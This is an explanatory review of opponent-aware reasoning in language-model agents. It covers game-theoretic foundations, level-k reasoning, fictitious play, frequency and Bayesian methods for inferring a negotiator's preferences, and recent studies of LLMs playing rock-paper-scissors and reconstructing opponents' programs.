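# Opponent-aware reasoning in language-model agents: inferring what the other party wants and will do, and testing for it

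## What it means to reason about an opponent

Opponent-aware reasoning means choosing an action based on an estimate of what another party wants, believes and is about to do. People do this when they haggle over a used car or bluff at cards. Language-model agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, may now also have to negotiate a price or play a game against a person or another model. An agent can follow the same routine against everyone or infer something about its particular opponent and act on that, though its behavior can look much the same from outside either way.

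"Opponent" can mean a bargaining partner as well as a rival. The term comes from chess and similar games, where much of the early research took place, according to Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). They define an opponent model as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction and returns a prediction about the other party, such as its next action, its goal, or whether it is an aggressive or defensive type. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the underlying human ability to infer other people's beliefs, intentions and goals.

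### Preferences, strategy and beliefs about oneself

An opponent's preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes. Its strategy is how it chooses actions, which can be written as a probability for each action given everything that has happened so far. Knowing one is not enough to infer the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules tell us that both players want to win, so only their strategies are uncertain. In bargaining, the strategy is often clear while the preferences are hidden. A seller who lowers the price by five pounds after every refusal has a predictable strategy, but may still hide the number the buyer needs, the reservation value, which is the worst deal the seller would accept.

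Preferences are worth estimating because they carry over to choices the opponent has never faced, which a record of past actions does little to predict. If the agent has an estimate of the opponent's utility function (a score for each outcome), it can work out which action would score highest and predict that one. Albrecht and Stone note that this method assumes the opponent does maximise some utility function.

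The agent may also need to model what the opponent believes about the agent itself, as the inspection game illustrates. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The employee scores by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer does not. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compare several ways of playing the employee. A reward learner repeats choices that were rewarded, without modeling the employer. A player with first-order beliefs estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that. A player using "influence play" also considers that the employer tracks how often the employee shirks, so shirking now makes an inspection more likely next time. For that reason, *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions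 after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of the same game in patients, treats alternation between working and shirking as a marker of theory of mind.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes all these situations as games, which consist of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, the numbers each player receives for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most bargaining is mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If a seller would take anything above £60 and a buyer would pay anything up to £100, both gain from a deal at any price in between, but they disagree about which price.

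A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a forecast of what the opponent will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people on a version of the game that pays 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This version is not zero-sum, although the paper calls it that, because the two players' payoffs add up to 2 when one of them wins and 0 when they tie. The usual scoring of 1, 0 and −1 is zero-sum. Under the paper's scoring, two players who took turns winning would each average 1 point a round, more than either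 gets from random play. The equilibrium is still to play each move one third of the time, and the scoring keeps the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An agent that always plays paper averages 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 1.25 points a round. Random play averages (3 + 0 − 1) / 3, or two thirds of a point, against any opponent.

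| Agent's play | Against a random opponent | Against one that plays rock half the time | Against one that always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.67 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Always paper | 0.67 | 1.25 | −1.00 |
| Always scissors | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second column shows when an opponent model is useless. Every move earns the same against an opponent at equilibrium, so even the best forecast adds nothing. A model helps only when the opponent departs from equilibrium in a way the agent can detect. Random play earns the agent 0.67 against both a careless opponent and a perfect one.

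### From history to payoff

Opponent-aware reasoning is a chain:

history → forecast of the opponent's action → best response → action → payoff

The agent uses the history, which is everything it has seen so far, to form a forecast: a probability q(b) for each action b that the opponent might take next. If u(a, b) is the agent's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays b, then the expected payoff of a is the sum of q(b) × u(a, b) over all the opponent's actions. The best response is the action a that maximizes this sum. Both parties then act, and their actions together determine the payoff. The round is added to the history and the process repeats, but now the opponent has also seen the agent's action.

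An agent may forecast its opponent's behaviour well and then fail to pick the best action given that forecast. It may also collect a good payoff without forecasting. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how to diagnose opponent modelling in language models, therefore scores the forecast, the response and the payoff separately. It argues that a model can do well in live play by exploiting regularities in actions or rewards, so payoff alone does not establish that the model has inferred anything about the opponent's beliefs.

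A fixed script is a rule for choosing moves without predicting what this particular opponent will do, though it may react to the last move. The best-known example is win-stay/lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move after a win and changes it after a loss. People easily drift into this rule. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* contrasts it with the more demanding equilibrium play, which requires a person to keep three moves balanced across hundreds of rounds.

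Win-stay/lose-shift can also beat random play without modelling the opponent. Against the opponent that plays rock half the time, it averages 0.75 a round if it picks at random between the other two moves whenever it shifts, whether it stays or shifts after a tie. That is more than random play earns, but less than the 1.25 earned by an agent that knows the opponent favours rock. The script does not track that preference. It repeats a move for as long as the move wins, and paper wins most often. An observer who saw only the score might wrongly credit the agent with a little insight into its opponent.

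The script does much worse once the opponent has a model of the agent, because an opponent that knows the rule never loses the round after a win or loss. After winning with rock, the script will play rock again, so the opponent plays paper. After losing with rock, it will play paper or scissors, so the opponent plays scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors.

### The cost of exploiting

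Always playing paper is also a pattern, and an opponent that notices it will switch to scissors. The agent's average then drops from 1.25 to −1 points a round, while the opponent earns 3. Researchers measure this exposure as exploitability. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling in games with hidden information, defines it as how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could get by best countering a strategy. The exploitability of always playing paper is 3 − 0.67, or 2.33 points a round, while that of random play is zero.

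If the opponent may have already switched to scissors for good, paper beats random play only when the agent is at least 74% confident that the old habit will continue. That is a fairly high threshold for a habit inferred from a few dozen rounds, and the opponent may have planted the habit on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes how an opponent can play one way at first, wait for the agent to build a model, and then exploit the agent's response to it.

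The serious losses come from opponents that change, and a slightly inaccurate model is a smaller worry. The same paper points out that a full best response to such a model does only slightly worse than it should. If the opponent in the example really plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, always playing paper still earns 0.90.

The usual remedy is to exploit the opponent only partially. Albrecht and Stone describe a family of methods with a parameter between 0 and 1, where the agent trusts its opponent model completely at one end and plays a safe strategy at the other. An agent that plays paper on a randomly chosen fifth of its rounds and plays randomly on the rest earns 0.78 against the opponent who favors rock, and can never average less than 0.33. In another version, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with a probability of 0.95 or 0.99 and otherwise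 plays whatever hurts the agent most. According to *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation*, this keeps most of the gain from a full best response while losing much less in the worst case.

### Reasoning levels

When an agent and its opponent model each other, one can count how many steps of "what does the other think I will do" each takes. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everybody to say 0, because at any higher number somebody gains by going lower.

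A level-0 player ignores the others and picks a number at random or because it stands out. Such guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and answers two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players and answers 22.2, a level-3 player answers 14.8, and so on towards zero. In general, a level-k player gives the best response to opponents at level k − 1.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people in four sessions. Their first guesses averaged 36.7. Almost half of the guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would produce, few went further, and nobody guessed 0. The best guess, given what the others did, was about 25. A player who guessed the equilibrium, 0, would therefore have missed by about 25, more than a player who stopped after two steps. To do well, a player had to estimate how far the others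 would reason.

Guesses fell when the same groups played again, but Nagel found little sign that players were reasoning more deeply. Most seem to have started instead from the previous round's average and gone down roughly as many steps as before.

Level-k theory makes the odd assumption that each player believes everyone else is exactly one step behind. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) instead has a player at step k respond to a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true relative proportions. The frequencies of the steps follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is its mean, and a mean of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. At that mean, a step-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, expects an average guess of 40, and guesses 26.7. This is closer to the winning guess in Nagel's sessions than the 22.2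 that level-k theory predicts for the same player. However, players in the cognitive hierarchy model still don't allow for others who think as many steps ahead as they do.

A player's level can be inferred from an action only if different levels lead to different actions, at least up to the depth one wants to measure (*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, 2026). Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition only up to level 2. If level 0 plays rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again, so a player who has reasoned three steps ahead makes the same move as one who has not reasoned at all. In the guessing game, a player's answer also depends on the starting number they assume. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives a sample message from a level-2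 player who assumes the others will start from 60, expects them to answer 40, and proposes two thirds of that, about 27, which falls between the textbook numbers for levels 1 and 2.

An agent can also reason several levels deep without being opponent-aware. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) separates a static level, chosen once for the whole game, from a dynamic one that can change between rounds. An agent that plays at level 2 against everyone forecasts a generic opponent's play, and its depth stays the same whatever the actual opponent does. If its forecast never draws on the actual opponent's play, the agent is following a fixed script by the definition above, even if its explanation sounds sophisticated.

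### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is the simplest opponent model that learns from the particular opponent. The agent counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the forecast for the next round, and plays the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played rock four times, paper twice and scissors twice, the agent forecasts a 50% chance of rock and 25% each for paper and scissors, so it plays paper.

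Fictitious play assumes that the opponent draws every move from the same distribution. An opponent that cycles through rock, paper, scissors in order breaks this assumption. It plays each move a third of the time, so the counts are almost useless for predicting its next move. The small differences between them are misleading, because rock always pulls ahead first and the agent answers with paper, but by then the opponent has moved on to paper and scissors. With ties in the forecast broken at random, fictitious play averages −0.11 a round against this opponent. Random play would average 0.67, and an agent that had noticed the rotation would earn 3.

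An agent can fix this by counting conditionally, for instance by tracking what the opponent plays after it has just played rock. This catches the rotation within a few rounds. Albrecht and Stone explain that it is hard to know what to condition on, because a forecast misses the pattern if it uses too little history and learns too slowly if it uses too much. Both players' moves over the last two rounds already make 81 different situations, and the 300-round games in the study by Wang and colleagues would supply fewer than four examples of each on average. Some methods give recent rounds more weight so that the model can follow an opponent that changes. Others start from the equilibrium strategy and gradually move towards the observed frequencies, so the agent doesn't have to rely on an arbitrary model in the opening rounds.

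These ideas developed mostly separately in economics and artificial intelligence. In economics, Keynes compared the stock market in 1936 to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest, and George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. Behavioural game theorists, who study how people actually play, later turned Keynes's contest into the experiments on depth of reasoning. In artificial intelligence, chess programs long relied on minimax, which assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. By the early 1990s, researchers were writing programs that exploited the limits of real opponents, and others that reasoned recursively about what the other side believed.

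## Inferring an opponent's preferences from its offers

An agent that knows what its opponent values can look for trades in which it gives up something the opponent cares about for something it wants more. Opponents rarely volunteer this information, because a seller who reveals the lowest acceptable price will probably be offered that price next. The agent therefore has to infer the opponent's preferences from the opponent's offers.

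Most research on the problem writes those preferences as a weighted sum. An offer o settles several issues, such as price, delivery time and warranty. Each issue i has a weight wᵢ for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Each possible value of an issue has a score Vᵢ between 0 and 1. The utility of the offer is then

U(o) = w₁V₁(o₁) + w₂V₂(o₂) + … + wₙVₙ(oₙ)

Suppose a laptop seller weights price at 0.5, warranty at 0.3 and delivery at 0.2. The seller's ideal offer scores 1 on every issue, so its utility is 1. Faster delivery that lowers the delivery score from 1 to 0.4 reduces the seller's utility by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, while the same drop in the price score would reduce it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A buyer in a hurry should therefore ask for faster delivery and pay the full price. The formula leaves out interactions between issues, such as a warranty that matters more on an expensive laptop.

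The buyer knows none of these numbers and has little evidence from which to infer them. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, put the typical length of a negotiation at 5 to 30 moves. A survey by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, notes that programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, but people may exchange only about ten. Knowing the order of the weights is often enough to find a good trade, and there are only six possible orders for three issues and 120 for five.

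### The frequency method

The frequency method counts how often things change. It assumes that an opponent starts with its favourite offer and gives way over time, conceding last on what matters most. An issue that stays the same from one offer to the next therefore gains weight. Suppose the seller makes these four offers in a negotiation with a limit of ten rounds:

| Round | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
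|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900 | 4 weeks | none |
| 2 | £900 | 3 weeks | none |
| 3 | £900 | 2 weeks | none |
| 4 | £900 | 2 weeks | 1 year |

Every issue starts with the same score, here one third. After each new offer, the buyer adds a bonus to every issue the seller left unchanged. The bonus equals the share of the negotiation still left, so it is 0.8 in round 2, 0.7 in round 3 and 0.6 in round 4. Price never changes, so it gains 2.1 in total, while warranty gains 1.5 and delivery 0.6. Dividing each score by the total gives estimated weights of 0.47 for price, 0.35 for warranty and 0.18 for delivery. These are close to the true weights because this seller behaves as the method assumes.

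The method also estimates the score of each value by counting how often the opponent has asked for it. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, give the example of an opponent that has asked for a Dell 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times. Dividing each count by the largest gives scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

This part of the method fails in the laptop negotiation. The seller offers two-week delivery twice and three-week and four-week delivery once each, so the method ranks two weeks as the seller's favorite, when it is actually the seller's biggest concession. Over thousands of offers, an opponent that concedes slowly would mostly repeat the values it likes, but four offers are too few for that pattern to appear.

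### The Bayesian method

The Bayesian method starts with a list of possible preferences and asks how well each would explain the offers. Suppose the buyer considers only two hypotheses, "price matters most" and "delivery matters most", and gives each a 50% chance. The seller then makes an offer that holds the price and concedes on delivery. Such an offer has a probability of 0.7 if price matters most and 0.2 if delivery does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that price matters most is now

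(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

If a second offer follows the same pattern and the buyer treats it as independent of the first, the calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.7²) / (0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.245 / 0.265 ≈ 92%

Each independent offer multiplies the odds in favour of price by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so a third would bring the probability to about 98%. If the seller's software sent the first offer twice, the second copy would contain no new information and the buyer's estimate should stay at 78%.

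Hindriks and Tykhonov derive probabilities like the 0.7 and 0.2 above from an assumed path of concessions, on which the opponent starts at a utility of 1 and gives up 0.05 a round. For each hypothesis, the agent calculates the latest offer's utility to the opponent and compares it with the utility on the assumed path for that round. The offer's probability under that hypothesis follows a bell curve and is highest when the two utilities match.

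With two issues, their method gives the more important one a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3. An offer that keeps the price score at 1 and lowers the delivery score to 0.7 is then worth 0.9 to a seller who cares most about price and 0.8 to one who cares most about delivery. If the assumed path puts the seller at 0.9 by this point, the offer fits the price hypothesis exactly and misses the delivery hypothesis by 0.1. The effect of that miss depends on the width of the bell curve, which reflects how much the agent trusts the assumed path. A standard deviation of 0.063 makes the offer 3.5 times as probable under the price hypothesis as under the delivery hypothesis, the same ratio as in the example above. A standard deviation of 0.2 makes it only 1.13 times as probable.

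The full method also has hypotheses about whether the opponent prefers high values, low values or a particular point in between on each issue. The opening offer helps distinguish these hypotheses, since the opponent presumably starts with its favourite value on every issue. A seller who opens with four-week delivery and then moves to two weeks probably prefers four, which the frequency count got wrong. But the opening offer gives no information about the weights, because an offer with the best value on every issue has a utility of 1 whatever the weights are.

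With three possible shapes for each issue, the number of hypotheses grows from 162 for three issues to over 200 billion for ten. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also offer an approximate version that updates each weight and each shape separately. They judged both versions by the resulting deals and left comparing the learned preferences with the true ones to later work.

Tunalı and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the simpler frequency models tended to beat Bayesian ones, partly because they assume less about the opponent and partly because they run faster, which leaves an agent time to explore more offers.

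### How language models compare

Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave eight language models the same task of estimating a negotiator's issue weights and value scores from its offers. The offers came from 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds between four negotiating programs, in five domains with 240 to 625 possible deals each. The models estimated each side's preferences separately, which made 120 inference tasks. The researchers compared the models with the plain frequency method and with a windowed version from Tunalı and colleagues, which compares blocks of offers instead of single ones, but not with a Bayesian estimator.

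The table shows the rank correlation between the opponent's true ranking of every possible deal and the ranking implied by each estimate. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The averages over the eight models are simple means of the published figures.

| Domain | Frequency | Windowed frequency | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 (o4-mini) |
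| Fruit | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 (o4-mini) |
| Holiday | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) |
| Island | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.85 (Grok 3) |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform the classical methods. In some domains the best of the eight models does, if it is picked after the results are known, but the evidence for any single model is weaker. Across the five domains, the plain frequency method averages 0.78, while the best single model, o4-mini, averages 0.76. The models trail most clearly in Island, the domain where the two sides' interests conflict most. Kuru and colleagues suggest that counting works well there because a few issues dominate and opponents behave more predictably.

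The models look better at estimating the size of the utilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates have an average root mean squared error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the frequency method and 0.20 for the windowed version. One likely reason is that plain counting gives a score of zero to any value the opponent has not yet offered, and there may be many such values after ten offers on issues with five values each.

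The prompt also helped the models by stating the assumptions of the frequency method: early offers reflect the opponent's ideals, later ones show concessions, and issues that change often matter less. The experiment therefore shows that the models could apply these assumptions to a list of offers, but not that they would have thought of them unprompted. All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

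Language models have a more obvious advantage when the opponent also talks. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, April 2026) combined a Bayesian estimator with GPT-4.1. Six parties negotiated over a sports facility, with five issues and 720 possible deals, only three of which were acceptable to everyone. GPT-4.1 turned each party's remarks into simple statements such as "prefers issue A" or "opposes option B2". The estimator assumed that the probability of a party expressing a preference for an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight. If the top issue of five has a weight of 5/15 and the bottom one 1/15, a remark that compensation matters is five times as likely from a party that ranks compensation first as from one that ranks it last. The estimator multiplied this probability by the probability of the party's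 offer and made the usual Bayesian update.

Across 500 negotiations per method, the mean squared error of the estimated scores was 159 for the combined method, 189 for the Bayesian method with offers alone, and 163 when GPT-4.1 estimated the scores directly. Each party's best possible deal was worth 100 points, and the typical error on a single option was about 13 points with all three methods. Using what the parties said clearly improved the estimates, but Bayesian inference added little to average accuracy over asking the model directly. It may still have helped in other ways, since all six parties agreed in 62% of negotiations when every agent used the combined method and in 32% when every agent relied on direct estimates.

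One party, the Environmental League, cared only about ecology and infrastructure, with 55 and 45 points. Direct estimation had an error of 129 for this party, compared with 201 for the combined method and 324 for offers alone. Konishi and colleagues follow Hindriks and Tykhonov in listing the possible rankings of the issues. If they also used the same weights for each rank, every hypothesis gave each issue between a fifteenth and a third of the total. The League's true preferences were then not among the hypotheses, so a Bayesian estimator could not have found them however much evidence it had.

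A third approach has the language model supply the probabilities itself. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scores how well the conversation fits each of six possible priority orderings, and a separate module uses the scores to update the posterior. The paper does not claim that the scores are calibrated probabilities, so orderings given a posterior of 92% may not be correct 92% of the time.

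Models' estimates are weaker when they have to read free-form negotiations between other models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues and then asked a model what the other side wanted. It identified the other side's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by an average of 23 points out of 100. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that Qwen3-235B agents in a car-buying task also beat chance from the conversation alone. The agents did much better with a list of the other side's priorities, but the list did not reliably get them better deals.

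Li and colleagues also found that the model partly projected its own preferences onto the other side. They showed it the same transcript twice, changing only its own payoffs. It correctly named the other side's top priority 67% of the time when its payoffs matched that side's true preferences, and 52% when they were reversed. The frequency and Bayesian estimators described above can't make this error because they don't use the agent's own payoffs. The finding comes from a single unnamed model, but it is a good reason to test language-model agents on opponents whose preferences differ from the agent's.

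### What breaks the inference

Short negotiations hurt the frequency method most. Tunalı and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one to every count and shrinking the differences between counts. In the laptop example, this raises the score of one-week delivery, which the seller never offered, from 0 to 0.76. The estimate is more cautious, but the method still wrongly ranks two weeks above four. A Bayesian agent can infer more from a few offers if it starts with good prior probabilities, for instance from earlier negotiations with similar sellers. A language model may have a rough prior of this kind from its training, which presumably included text about sellers liking high prices. But that prior won't indicate whether a particular person would rather go on holiday to Paris or Berlin.

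Opponents also concede for tactical reasons. A seller might concede on price late in the negotiation because the gains on everything else make up for it, or vary its offers at random to hide a pattern. Some programs repeat one offer for long stretches. The frequency method then adds the same bonus to every issue's weight each round, so the weights drift towards equality, even though the opponent may care about only one issue.

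The windowed method helps with all of this by comparing blocks of offers. It raises an issue's weight only if the issue's values keep the same distribution from one block to the next while the opponent concedes on other issues, and it counts later evidence less. In 3,200 simulated negotiations, Tunalı and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the issues. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 with the plain method to 0.78 with the windowed one against an opponent that tends to repeat its offers, and from 0.38 to 0.67 against one that concedes quickly. But the windowed method needs many offers. In the 20-round negotiations of Kuru and colleagues, it did worse than the plain method on average, and much worse in the Car domain.

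A Bayesian agent can allow for tactics by widening the bell curve, but it then learns more slowly. If the opponent's offers follow no pattern, the agent's probabilities stay spread across many hypotheses, which is a useful warning. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that the agent should then hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer.

Sometimes the offers fit several sets of weights equally well. After three rounds of the laptop negotiation, the seller has changed neither price nor warranty, so its offers don't show which matters more. The frequency method gives each a weight of 0.46, which implies they are equally important. A Bayesian agent would instead give "price first" and "warranty first" the same probability, which leaves the question open. Language models can in principle report such doubt too, but the model that Li and colleagues tested did so badly. Its average confidence was 0.54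 when it identified the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it didn't.

The agent can try to settle the question with its next offer. In a method Baarslag and colleagues describe, the agent sends back the opponent's package with one issue changed. If the opponent refuses, the original value of that issue was probably important to it. An agent that can talk could also ask, if it has some reason to believe the answer.

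Bluffing is the hardest problem, because a bluffer deliberately produces the evidence that these methods look for. A seller who cares mainly about delivery might refuse to move on price for several rounds, then "give in" in exchange for a slow delivery date. The frequency method will count price as important and cannot detect the bluff. The combined method of Konishi and colleagues relies on the parties' remarks being broadly true, and they leave giving less weight to remarks that conflict with the offers to future work.

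A Bayesian agent can include bluffing among its hypotheses, but this limits how much it can learn. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the seller is bluffing throughout, making the offers that a seller with the opposite priorities would make. The two offers in the worked example then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.355 if price matters most to the seller, and 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.175 if delivery does. The buyer's confidence that price matters most drops from 92% to 67%. Further offers of the same kind cannot raise it above 70%, because a bluffer who cares about delivery makes the same offers as a sincere seller who cares about price.

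To get past that limit, the buyer needs evidence that is hard to fake. It could offer a higher price in return for faster delivery. A seller who really cares about price would accept, while the bluffer would have to refuse or take a deal it likes less.

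## Predicting an opponent's strategy from its play

When only the opponent's strategy is hidden, as in rock-paper-scissors, the agent has to forecast the opponent's next move from its earlier ones, and the forecast depends on what the agent counts. Suppose it has played seven rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | rock | rock | scissors | paper | rock | paper | scissors | ? |
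| Opponent | scissors | paper | paper | rock | scissors | paper | scissors | ? |

From round 2 on, this opponent has played whatever beats the agent's previous move, so it will play rock in round 8. An agent that counts the opponent's moves finds three scissors, three papers and one rock, and rates rock the least likely. An agent that counts what the opponent plays after each of the opponent's own moves predicts paper, because the opponent followed scissors with paper both times. Both forecasts lead the agent to play scissors, which loses to rock. The agent gets the right forecast only if it counts what the opponent plays after each of the agent's moves, and even then it has only one earlier example, from rounds 3 and 4.

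The agent could instead write the rule as a short program: "play the move that beats the other player's last move". A program like this can predict the opponent's response to a move the agent has never tried. But many other programs also fit seven rounds, so the prediction may be wrong.

### People and models against 15 bots

Wang and colleagues compared how well people and language models find such rules in 300-round games against 15 bots. Seven bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win about nine rounds in ten. The four simplest either cycle through the moves or respond to the player's last move, as in the example above. Two others choose their next move according to whether they just won, lost or tied, and the seventh and hardest uses both that result and its own previous change of move. The remaining eight bots adapt to the player by tracking patterns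 in the player's moves, predicting the next move and playing whatever beats it.

The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each play 20 games against every bot.

| Bots | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.1 |
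|---|---|---|---|
| Four simplest fixed rules | Well above chance | Well above chance | Mostly higher than people |
| Two rules based on the last result | Near chance | Near chance | Clearly better than people |
| Hardest fixed rule | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

The three stronger models learned faster than people, reaching a near-optimal win rate earlier in the game, though people eventually reached a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it struggled with the growing history.

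Memory may explain some of the difference in speed. The models received the full list of earlier rounds before every move, whereas people saw the result of each round and then had to remember it. The prompt also asked the models to consider the opponent's strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done so without being asked. But people knew the bots' strategies were fixed, which the prompt didn't mention.

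Progress has been quick. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 10-round games in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance, and GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but played worse than people.

### Programs that imitate the players

To explain these differences, the researchers searched for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly edit programs and keeps those that score well. The search started from a program that plays at random and rewarded both accurate prediction and simplicity. For each player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

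All five programs have two parts. One part learns how well each move has paid off, in most of the programs separately for each combination of the two players' last moves. The other is an opponent model, whose size varies:

| Player | Numbers in the opponent model | What they track |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 9 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move |
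| GPT-5.1 | 27 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves |

The search penalised complexity, so it favoured a bigger table only if that table predicted the player's choices better. A bigger table could do so only if those choices depended on the order of the opponent's moves. The choices of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 apparently did, while three simple frequencies were enough to describe how people responded to the opponent on average.

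Larger opponent models, which Wang and colleagues suggest account for the higher win rates, are probably only part of the explanation. The stronger models' clearest advantage was against the two bots that respond to the last result. A table of the bot's own moves can't fully capture such a rule, because the result also depends on what the player did. The part of the program that learns payoffs can capture it, but the human program's payoff table is the same size as those for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1. Unlike the human program, the models' programs also learn from moves they didn't make. After losing with rock to paper, for instance, they adjust the value of scissors, which would have won. This could speed up learning even if they predict the opponent no better.

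All five programs are level-1 players in level-k theory. They predict the opponent's next move from its past moves, but don't model what the opponent predicts they will do. This puts them at a disadvantage against the adaptive bots, which are also level-1 players. Suppose a bot has detected that the player usually follows rock with paper. The next time the player plays rock, the bot will play scissors in the following round. A level-2 player would anticipate this and play rock again. Even the strongest models did only slightly better than random play against the two hardest adaptive bots.

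The researchers don't claim that the players actually work this way. They selected the programs for how well they predicted behaviour, and quite different programs can do that about equally well. Most, but not all, of the programs that fitted people and Gemini 2.5 Pro well contained an opponent model. The programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 also predicted each other's choices almost as well as their own, even though their tables differ in size. The predictions are also far from perfect. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.33 and perfect prediction scores 1, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49. Researchers would have to look at a model's internal computations to find out whether it keeps something like these tables.

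### Reconstructing an opponent's program

The rock-paper-scissors bots follow rules that fit in a sentence or two. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the harder task of reconstructing opponents whose programs are up to 443 lines long. The 75 hidden programs were the 15 highest-rated of 40 candidates in each of five games: poker, BattleSnake, and the programming games Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Language models had written the programs for earlier tournaments.

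The model works on its reconstruction for five rounds. In each round, it sees the hidden program play 20 opponents, along with the situations in which its current reconstruction would have acted differently. It can then edit its code. It may also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to see how the hidden program reacts. It can't place the hidden program directly in a situation of its choice, so a probe has to steer the game there.

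The researchers score a reconstruction by comparing its actions with the hidden program's in situations from the hidden program's games. Each difference is measured from 0 (identical) to 1. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In poker, the size of the bet matters. If the hidden program has 1,000 chips and bets 100, a reconstruction that bets 90 is off by about 0.02, one that checks is off by 0.67, and one that folds is off by 1. The final score is the share of the starter program's distance from the hidden program that the model removes. If the starter program is 0.50 away and the reconstruction is 0.15 away, the score is 70%.

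Twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance. With OpenAI's Codex coding tool and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 reached 83%, so the lower figures partly reflect the minimal tools the models had. These scores use the best of the five rounds. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the reconstructions ended up worse than in an earlier round.

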